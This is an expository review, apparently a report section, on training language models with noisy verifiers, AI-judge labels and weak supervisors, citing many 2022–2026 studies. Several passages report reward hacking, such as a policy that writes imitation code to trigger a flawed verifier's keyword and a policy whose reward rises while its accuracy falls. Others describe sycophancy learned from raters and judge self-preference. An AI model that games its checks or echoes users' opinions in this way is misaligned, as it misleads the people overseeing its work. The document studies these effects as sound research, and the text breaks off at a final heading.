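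Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they reversed every test result for the whole group of answers with a set probability. The model's final score was within 1 point of clean training at noise rates up to 20%, about 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower from 40%. The data don't fully support the title, because there were only 90 validation problems and the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

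Reversing a whole group is also a mild form of noise. It flips the sign of each advantage, so at a 20% noise rate the average signal keeps its direction and is 60% as strong. Noise that scrambles the ranking within a group appears to do more harm. At a 10% noise rate, flipping individual test results lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.854, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted the test results. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader. With the smaller grader, the true score then fell while the grader's rewards rose. Each result comes from a single run.

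In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a harder kind of error by replacing correct keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of keys wrong, results in most settings stayed close to those from training on correct keys. Above 30%, results varied widely by model and subject. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with 70% of keys wrong, but Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, deteriorated once 50% of keys were wrong.

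On mathematics, Llama's training reward was nearly the same regardless of how many answer keys were wrong, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama often gave correct answers that its written reasoning didn't support, and they concluded that it was memorizing. They then further pretrained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. After that, it improved even when 70% of the keys were wrong.

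*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) makes the opposing case. Earlier researchers had trained a model on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong, and its score on the MATH-500 benchmark came within 5% of that from clean training. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset using GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a second model and manual inspection. They found that the "wrong" answers in 16.4% of it were right, often because the original key listed only one of several valid answers, and removed those examples.

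Training on the remaining keys left the model's MATH-500 score 9 points lower than clean training did, about the same as rewarding it only for putting its answer in a box. Training on keys made of random numbers left it worse than before training.

Zhu and Kang also tested real annotation errors in a dataset of questions to translate into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 examples, or 62%. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

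| Study | How the errors arose | Share wrong | Loss compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Each verdict flipped independently | FP 20%, FN 10% | 2.2 points |
| Plesner and colleagues | Whole groups reversed, redrawn each time | 20%; 30% | Under 1 point; about 2 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | Model's most frequent wrong answer as key | 30% | Small in most settings |
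| Zhu and Kang | Model's wrong answers as keys, rechecked | 10%; 100% | 1.5 points; 9.8 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Real annotation errors | 62% | 5.7% to 12.1% |

At low error rates, the two sides report similar losses in performance but describe them differently. The "destructive" results come from data that was mostly or entirely wrong. Even with every answer key wrong, Zhu and Kang's model solved more problems after training than before when it had one attempt per problem, though it solved fewer when it had several.

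Gupta and Joshi attribute the remaining conflict to the kind of error, since random flips partly cancel and wrong keys drawn from the model's own mistakes don't. That explains why Plesner and colleagues found more tolerance than Zhu and Kang, but not the results of Rahman and colleagues, who also used the model's own mistakes. Rahman and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had solved at least once in 16 attempts, so it was always capable of producing the correct answer. Some of their replacement keys may also have been right, since mistakes in the original key are likely to show up among a model's most frequent "wrong" answers.

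The evidence on both sides is narrow, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. Results for other models can be much worse. In one study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with rewards flipped on 30%.

### Random rewards that appear to work

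Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A verifier that gives random rewards ignores the answer, so it has J = 0 and training on its rewards should have achieved nothing. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on a newer test, AIME 2025.

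One explanation for the gains is that GRPO's limit on the size of each update favors habits the model already has, such as solving problems in the style of computer code. Another is that Qwen had already seen the test. It could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from the first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A third group of researchers found gains in other models too and attributed them to the strength of the starting model. The cause is still unsettled, but a rising score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a model learned from its rewards.

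### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A verifier that makes few errors at the start of training can still ruin a policy if those errors follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that was correct except for one deliberate flaw.

In one experiment, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model stopped calculating and wrote imitation code with invented output. Its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model opened with that word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A verifier that accepted near misses also halted progress. Within about 50 steps it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so the answers in each group earned nearly the same reward and the model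 had little to learn from.

Systematic false negatives did less damage. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect verifier. Training rewards a policy for moving away from answers the verifier wrongly rejects and toward those it wrongly accepts. As the policy shifts, the false-positive rate rises and J falls, so a J measured before training can be badly misleading.

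A policy's average reward can rise during training while its accuracy falls. Suppose 50% of its answers are correct and 10% are wrong but accepted, and training changes these shares to 45% and 25%. The average reward then rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no analysis of the training record can detect the drop in accuracy, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Detecting it requires independent checks on a sample of accepted answers. Moya and colleagues use such checks to correct the training updates, and report that this reversed a decline in a language model's accuracy.

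### What correction methods recover

A developer who knows the error rates can shift and rescale the rewards to undo the errors on average, as CleanRM does with labels. GRPO's normalization would cancel this change, so the developer has to apply the correction after normalizing. A variant needs only the false-negative rate, which a developer can estimate by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small grading model. Gupta and Joshi report that this variant raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 with artificial false negatives, but added only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

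Zhu and Kang gave the same variant the true error rates, and it still failed on wrong keys. With half the keys wrong, it and four other modified algorithms did about as well as ordinary GRPO, and 3.1 to 7.3 points worse than training with correct keys. Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct, so they adjust rewards the same way on every problem. They can't reverse the signal from wrong keys without also reversing it from correct ones.

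Yang and colleagues repair the keys during training instead. Practice on correctly keyed problems also improves the model's answers to wrongly keyed ones, at least early on. Their method replaces a key with the model's most common answer once that answer has grown steadily more frequent and has stayed the most common over time. With half the keys wrong, the average score rose from 35.5 to 41.9 for active errors and from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive ones, about the same as with 10% inactive errors. With 90% active errors, the score reached only 25.1, compared with 24.8 for the untrained model. Like the ten reward models that voted on HH-RLHF labels, the method can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time, and it might even replace a correct key with that mistake.

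### What carries over to human preferences

Random errors weaken the training signal in the same way in both settings, and reverse it past the same point. A misconception shared among raters resembles an active wrong key, because a policy can easily write the agreeable answer about leftover rice, and training then reinforces it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of reinforcement learning from preferences in which errors that depended on the content significantly weakened a method designed to resist noise.

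These reassuring results apply less well to human comparisons of two answers. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so a wrong key often matches nothing the policy writes. In one experiment that used the model's majority answer as the key, only 37% of the keys were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. In a comparison, every wrong label favors the worse answer. Plesner and colleagues also redrew their errors each time a problem came up, whereas a rater's mistake is repeated on every pass through the dataset.

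Wrong labels can also spread further in RLHF, because a reward model applies what it learned from a wrong comparison to prompts that no rater saw, whereas a wrong answer key rewards wrong answers to only one problem. They are also harder to correct. Zhu and Kang could identify the wrong keys because their problems had checkable answers, but when two raters disagree about whether a short answer or a thorough one is better, there may be no correct label.

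## Replacing human labels with a model's judgments

AI feedback replaces the rater with a language model, which compares the answers according to written instructions. Anthropic introduced the method in 2022, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, the "constitution", one of which favors what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Training had five steps:

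1. A model already trained by RLHF to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.
2. The researchers had it criticize each answer according to a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite the answer. They repeated this four times per prompt.
3. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model, the judge, chose between them according to a randomly chosen principle.
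5. A reward model trained on the judge's choices together with human comparisons for helpfulness, and the policy trained against that reward model.

| Ingredient | Source |
|---|---|
| 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness | People |
| 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness | The judge |
| 42,496 of the harmful prompts | People |
| The other 140,335 harmful prompts | A pretrained model |
| Principles and worked examples for the judge | The researchers |

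People therefore supplied over 40% of the comparisons. A sincere user's question about leftover rice would probably have counted as a helpfulness prompt, so the reward model would have learned the raters' misconception, as it does in ordinary RLHF.

Human labels also had indirect effects. The model that rewrote the harmful answers had been trained on human comparisons of helpfulness. The judge in the main version was a pretrained model with no preference training, but a second version used the helpful RLHF model, which reasoned step by step before choosing. If raters had taught that model to favor agreement, it could have done the same when judging harmlessness.

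The judge's labels were probabilities. If it put 70% on answer A, the reward model was trained toward 70%, which worked much better than rounding to 100%. When the judge reasoned step by step, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%. A 60% label trains the reward model toward a score gap of only 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a 99% label, so the limit weakens the effect of both the judge's confident mistakes and its confident correct choices. The mistakes still favor the wrong answer, and at β = 0.1 a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of that answer by about 58.

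Anthropic still uses a constitution to train its model Claude. Earlier versions listed standalone principles, but *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. A model shaped partly by earlier human and AI labels therefore interprets the constitution for later models.

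### Ten raters or one judge

A model judge applies the same standard to every pair and doesn't get tired, so it makes fewer random errors than a crowd of human labelers. But when that standard is wrong, it makes the same mistake throughout the dataset.

Suppose ten raters label each question, and each rater is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. Now suppose instead that a judge that is wrong on 30% of questions labels each one once, and the developer copies that label ten times.

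| | Ten independent raters | One judge, copied ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 30% | 30% |
| Questions with a wrong majority (ties broken by coin toss) | 9.9% | 30% |
| Questions with ten identical labels | 2.8% | 100% |

The judge's labels are wrong on three times as many questions as the raters' majority, though they look far more reliable because they never conflict. The judge would need an error rate below about 10% to beat the majority. Running the judge ten times instead of copying its label would help only if its errors varied from run to run.

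Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a reward model can't rely on a majority vote and has to pool labels on similar questions instead. The correct labels in the pool can outweigh a rater's misclick, but a judge model that wrongly treats reheating as destroying the toxin will mislabel most questions about leftovers in the same way. A judge with a 10% error rate can therefore make the reward model less accurate on a particular subject than raters with a 16% error rate would, even though the judge produces fewer wrong labels overall.

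The example overstates the raters' reliability, since they often share misconceptions too. A model judge trained on text about the toxin may do better than raters who haven't read about it.

### Comparisons of human and AI feedback

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk with pairs of models and choose the better reply, which gave 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on AI labels were more harmless than those trained on human labels.

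Part of this advantage came from a change of instructions. The human labels came from an earlier project in which raters simply chose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasions such as "I can't answer that". The crowdworkers in the new test were told to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one, so they penalized the model trained on human labels for behavior those labels had encouraged. The two groups of workers also came from different contractors, so the result doesn't show that the judge applied the same standard better than people did.

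AI feedback has a practical advantage when developers discover that their instructions were wrong. They can rewrite a principle and have the judge relabel everything, whereas human raters would have to start again. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction after overtrained models became preachy and told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of their replies to hostile prompts. The change seemed to help, though they did not measure its effect.

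The best-known direct comparison, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), is also dated by now. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one policy on human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2 model, then had human raters judge the results. For summaries, raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the supervised starting model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. When raters compared the two policies directly, they chose each equally often. For helpful dialogue, the win rates over the starting model were 63% with AI labels and 64% with human labels. On prompts that invited harmful answers, 88% of the replies from the policy trained on AI labels were harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels.

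These results show that AI labels could replace human ones without ordinary raters noticing a loss. But they can't reveal errors that the judge shared with those raters. If the judge and the raters had both liked the friendly answer about rice, a policy that recommended reheating would have scored well.

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues questioned how much the feedback contributed. Many projects at the time fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then improved it with preference labels from GPT-4. When the researchers used GPT-4 for the answers too, supervised fine-tuning alone outperformed the existing AI-feedback pipelines. Most of the apparent benefit of the feedback had come from switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a stronger teacher.

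### Order, length and family resemblance

A judge can favor an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues measured three such biases in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), using models that are now obsolete:

- **Position.** GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the researchers swapped the order of the answers in 65% of cases. An early version of Claude did so in only 24%.
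- **Length.** The researchers lengthened answers by adding a reworded copy of a list the answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.
- **Self-preference.** Compared with human raters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher, and Claude gave its own about 25 points more. The sample was too small to establish that self-preference was the cause.

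Position bias is the easiest to remove, since a developer can show each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. If the order of the answers is random, position bias acts much like random noise because it favors neither kind of answer on average. Length bias and self-preference are more harmful in training because they consistently reward a feature that the policy can learn to produce.

Self-preference extends to related models. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined judges related to the model that had written a student model's training data. The two could be the same model, models from the same family, or a model and another trained on its output. The researchers trained students on answers from different teachers and had those teachers judge the students against each other. The judges tended to favor their own students, even though they were poor at recognizing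 which answers those students had written, so hiding the models' names wouldn't solve the problem.

During training, a judge from the teacher's family will tend to label answers in that family's style as better, and the policy then moves toward that style. If a related model also runs the final evaluation, it will score the change as an improvement. An unrelated judge or a human check can show whether the answers got better or only changed in style, unless it has the same bias.

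### How noisy AI-labeled datasets are

By one 2026 estimate, AI labels contain far fewer errors than human ones. Pan and colleagues ran an error detector that flagged 6.09% of samples in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, and 38.97% in the human-labeled HH-RLHF.

But the detector appears to handle comparisons such as those in HH-RLHF badly. HelpSteer is a fairer match for UltraFeedback because people labeled it by scoring single answers. The detector flagged only 3.58% of HelpSteer, and 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, which people and models labeled together. So among datasets of the same type, UltraFeedback, which was labeled entirely by AI, had the highest estimate.

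None of these figures captures a judge's consistent mistakes. If a judge gives every long answer an extra point, the detector's classifier learns to predict that point and flags nothing. For AI-labeled data, a low estimate may mean only that the judge was consistent.

UltraFeedback shows how one error can spread through an AI-labeled dataset. GPT-4 had written a critique of each answer and given it an overall score from 1 to 10. In late 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling software, sorted the preferred answers by score and read the ones at the top. Many had a score of 10 but a harsh critique. The critiques were sound, but the recorded scores were wrong. The dataset's creators confirmed that many of the 2,628 answers with a score of 10 should have had a 1.

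The errors affected about 1% of the roughly 256,000 answers in the dataset, but could have affected a larger share of preference pairs. Hugging Face had built training pairs for its Zephyr model by taking the highest-scoring of four answers to each prompt as the winner. An answer wrongly scored 10 would almost always win, so up to about 4% of the 64,000 pairs could have rewarded one of the worst answers.

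Zephyr nevertheless became one of the strongest small open models of its time. Argilla rebuilt the preferences from GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and used them to train a similar model called Notus. On the AlpacaEval and MT-Bench benchmarks, the two models performed about equally. Notus won 91.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 90.6% for Zephyr, but scored slightly lower on MT-Bench, with 7.30 against 7.34. Errors in at most 4% of pairs would probably do little harm if they were scattered across subjects. Both benchmarks also used GPT-4 as the judge and measured average quality, so they could easily have missed damage to a particular kind of answer.

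The creators repaired the scores using the same separate ratings. They changed an answer's overall score from 10 to 1 if its ratings were very low, kept the 10 if the ratings were high, and had a model rescore the rest. They could do this because GPT-4 had given each answer separate ratings as well as an overall score. Labels can't be checked this way in a dataset that stores only the winner of each pair.

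### Sending the doubtful cases to people

A developer can also let a model label everything and ask people to check the labels most likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose a way to find them:

1. A general-purpose model labels all the pairs according to the developer's instructions.
2. A reward model trains on these labels, and the developer sorts the pairs by the score gap between the labeled winner and loser.
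3. Pairs with large positive gaps keep their labels. Where the reward model strongly contradicts the label, the method flips it.
4. People label pairs from the doubtful region in between, starting near the ones that were flipped.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, and the process repeats.

On HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries, this method matched the accuracy of a fully human-labeled dataset with only 6% to 7% of the human labels. Policies trained by DPO on the resulting data did better than those trained on the fully human-labeled data. So few human labels were enough because the AI judge's errors were concentrated in pairs with low or negative gaps.

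The approach depends on the judge being right about the easy cases. If the judge consistently approves of reheating rice, the reward model learns to approve too, and the wrong labels end up among the pairs with the largest positive gaps. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of those pairs before continuing, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 checks, and only about one would cover a subject that makes up 1% of the data.

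### When the experts disagree too

Correcting a judge also requires people who know the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied the task of choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research, on which even specialists often disagree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

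Before the discussions, two researchers choosing between the same two proposals agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. If every pair of proposals had a right answer and the researchers erred independently, they would each be wrong about 38% of the time. After the discussions, overall agreement was 49%. It was higher, at 68%, only among preferences that researchers then held with strong confidence, which implies an error rate of 20% under the same assumptions. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

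For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. The others scored as low as about 41%, and almost all were within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably.

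Errors in the expert labels don't explain the gap between the model and the researchers. If the researchers' 77% agreement with each other reflects independent errors, their labels are wrong about 13% of the time. A judge that matches 60% of the expert labels would then be right on about 64% of pairs, compared with 87% for a researcher.

The models' mistakes also followed a pattern. The instructions told both the researchers and the models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. But when both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that they had based 42% of their choices on that question. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with the experts 69% of the time. Claude had written both proposals in every pair, so a preference for Claude's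 own work over other models' can't explain the errors.

Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, so position bias persisted in 2026. The models most sensitive to order also tended to be the least accurate, even though the researchers averaged over both orders. Sample judgments from the experts helped some models but not others. The models often used these samples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked, a shortcut that wouldn't help with a new researcher.

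Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A commenter on the forum post that announced *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough opportunity to form a considered opinion. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort may well help, since Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest, but the other models did not improve consistently at higher settings.

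Models do much better at research when the results can be scored. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI development. The models designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the score depended on the outcome. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing time, a 2.3-fold advantage (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). *TasteVal* and *TASTE* test different skills, but experiments could correct a model's bad ideas in *TasteVal*, whereas models in *TASTE* had to judge proposals without any test results.

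A developer training a model to choose safety research would therefore have poor labels from either source. If a judge is right on 64% of pairs and its errors are independent, the earlier rule implies that training needs about 13 times as many labels as with a perfect judge. The errors on *TASTE* were not independent, so even with that many labels, the policy would learn to write proposals that answer the question neatly, whether or not the research is worth doing.

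## Stronger models trained on a weaker model's labels

A model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Ye and colleagues trained a larger model on a small model's demonstrations, and the larger model outperformed the small one in every setting they tried. If strong models did this reliably, developers could train models that are better than their supervisors even on subjects such as safety research, where raters and AI judges both label poorly.

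Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the founding experiment on this idea at OpenAI. They wanted to know what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of the fallible people:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, recording its probability for each answer.
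3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to show the best the student could have done. This is the ceiling.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right on 60% of test questions, the student on 75% and the ceiling model on 90%, then PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling model despite the faulty labels, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

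The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The table shows how much of the gap the students recovered on three kinds of task.

| Task | Weak labels alone | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss raised it to nearly 80% |
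| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the answers without their labels added 10 to 20 points |

Burns and colleagues reported that GPT-4, when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. With their smallest supervisor, the median recovery was about 25%.

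Reward modeling is the closest of the three tasks to RLHF, and it gave the worst results. Its "correct" labels were people's recorded comparisons from ChatGPT's training data, including any mistakes. The 10% figure therefore measures how well a student trained on a small model's imitation of people's choices recovers the choices themselves. A student that corrected a misconception those people shared would have scored lower.

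### Letting the student disagree

The confidence loss trains the student partly on its own answers. For a question with two possible answers, the student's training target is

(1 − α) × (supervisor's probability) + α × (student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1).

The weight α rises from zero to its maximum over the first fifth of training, so the student learns what the task is before its own predictions carry much weight. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students.

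Suppose the supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of only 30%, but the student leans toward it. With α = 0.75, the target for the correct answer is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so training pushes the student toward the right answer despite the label. If the student leans toward the wrong answer, the target for the correct answer falls to 7.5%, and training reinforces the mistake more than the label alone would. UDPO has the same weakness, since it also discounts labels that contradict the model.

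The recovery of nearly 80% was for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. For small students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. The method also relied on the researchers knowing that both answers were equally common. They set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as a yes, which is practical only for tasks with a few fixed answers.

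### How many mistakes the students copied

A student can recover half the gap and still copy most of its supervisor's mistakes. In the 60–75–90 example, suppose the student keeps 95% of the supervisor's correct labels and copies 55% of its mistakes. It then answers 57% of questions correctly by agreeing with the supervisor and another 18% by disagreeing, for a total of 75%. It agrees with the supervisor on 79% of questions.

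Agreement reveals how much copying has taken place. If a supervisor's accuracy is a and the student copies a share c of its mistakes, then on two-choice questions

agreement − student accuracy = (1 − a)(2c − 1).

Burns and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, the student's agreement with its supervisor was consistently high on all three tasks. It was often well above the supervisor's own accuracy, which can't happen unless the student copies some of the supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few of its most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which happens only if the student copies fewer than half of the mistakes.

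Larger students copied fewer of the weaker model's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them and their training rewarded doing so. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models do not easily fit the errors of other pretrained models, at least with limited data.

Longer training increased the copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward-modeling task often rose and then fell, well before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have increased the share of the gap recovered by about 5 points on this task and about 15 points on language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. On the language tasks, using the weak labels to decide when to stop recovered 10 points less than using the correct ones. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*,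 Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude from error bounds that too much optimization makes the student rely too heavily on the weak labels.

### Random errors and errors that are easy to imitate

Two sets of labels with the same accuracy can produce students with very different accuracy. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues compared kinds of error on SciQ, a set of science questions. Their supervisors and students were linear classifiers trained on a model's internal representation of each question. The supervisors used only some of the features and the students used all of them, so a student could reproduce its supervisor's mistakes exactly. These students hardly improved on their supervisors. When the researchers instead used correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisors' accuracy, the students became substantially more accurate than their labels.

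When the researchers randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor whose errors the student could imitate, the student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. The student learned the patterned errors but not the random ones, as expected from the earlier analysis of reward models.

Another experiment fine-tuned full models on labels with equal error rates but different patterns of error. One pattern put all the errors on the longest prompts, and another, closer to sabotage, put them on the questions that a strong model answered correctly with the most confidence. The share of the gap recovered varied widely between patterns. Students learned the long-prompt errors much faster than a real supervisor's mistakes. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

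In the most extreme test, the researchers included the supervisor's opinion in every prompt, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" A student could then match the labels by repeating the opinion. Average recovery fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

That test closely resembles a common situation in RLHF, where the prompt contains the user's opinion. For example, a user might ask about leftover rice and add that reheating surely makes it safe. If raters tend to share the opinions users state, the easiest way for a model to predict the labels is to repeat those opinions.

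### Why a student sometimes corrects its supervisor

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student model corrects a mistake in the weaker model's labels when it can't reproduce that mistake without also getting other examples wrong.

Their example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse is true. A student model that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly, including its mistakes. But if the student represents what reviews mean, it gives similar labels to reviews with similar meanings, so it can't easily copy the rule's mistake of labelling a glowing review negative because it calls the villain horrible.

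Two examples are neighbors if they are close variants, such as paraphrases. The expansion condition, with constant c, covers every large set of correctly labeled examples that a possible student answers correctly. If such a set contains a share p of the correctly labeled examples, its neighbors must include a share greater than c × p of the mislabeled ones. If c is 0.8 and the student is right on 90% of the correctly labeled examples, more than 72% of the mislabeled examples have a neighbor that the student gets right. A student that gives neighbors the same answer must then get those mislabeled examples right too.

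For a student that always treats neighbors alike, Lang and colleagues prove that

true error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c),

where α is the error rate of the labels and D is how often the student disagrees with them. If α and D are both 20%, the bound is 16% at c = 0.8, so the student is more accurate than its labels. At c = 0.5 the bound is 25%, which guarantees no improvement.

They estimated c for the film reviews by having language models write paraphrases. The table shows the results for reviews that the rule labeled.

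| True class | Measured c | Rule's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews and did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. Based on the published disagreement rates, it copied about 14% of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews and 59% of those on positive reviews. These shares are approximate because each published figure is the worst of five training runs.

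Errors that come from a misconception shared by raters are likely to fail the expansion condition. If most raters approve of reheating rice, they will also approve when the question is about pilaf or is worded differently. The mislabeled examples then have mostly mislabeled neighbors, and c is close to zero. These questions can't be treated as a class of their own either, because most of their labels are wrong and the theorem requires an error rate below one half within each class.

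Pretraining could still help the student avoid the raters' mistake about leftover rice. Suppose the student represents leftover rice as similar to other foods whose toxins survive heating, and the raters labeled those foods correctly. To copy the mistake, the student would have to treat similar foods differently. Whether it corrects the mistake therefore depends on whether it connects rice to something the raters got right.

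### Inheriting only the errors a student can represent

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) restates a theorem by Charikar and colleagues that relates the student's improvement over its supervisor to how far the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels. For predictions scored by squared error, the student's average error is at most the supervisor's average error minus the average squared difference between the two. If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the average squared difference is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. The theorem assumes that the student can represent the true function and any weighted average of two functions available to it, and that training finds the best fit to the weak labels.

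A student model that can fit all of its supervisor's errors no longer disagrees with the supervisor, so it is not guaranteed to improve on it. A more flexible student can therefore do worse, because it can fit more of the errors.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) extends this to several supervisors, for a student that learns by fitting fixed features. The student's error is the part of the truth it can't represent plus the part of the supervisors' combined error that it can represent. In one example, two sets of supervisors each have an average squared error of 5, but a student has an error of 3 after learning from one set and 6 after learning from the other. The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one to choose.

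They also prove that unlimited unlabeled data can't show whether training on weak labels will help. They construct two worlds in which the supervisors give identical answers but the correct answers differ. A student trained on one supervisor's labels has an error 3 points lower than the supervisor's in one world and 1 point higher in the other. Comparing supervisors with each other reveals how their errors differ but not the error they share. A small set of correct labels can show whether the training will help. The number of correct labels needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student.

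Length, tone and agreement with the user are simple features, so by this account a student should learn almost all of its teacher's bias toward them.

### Supervisors with a systematic bias

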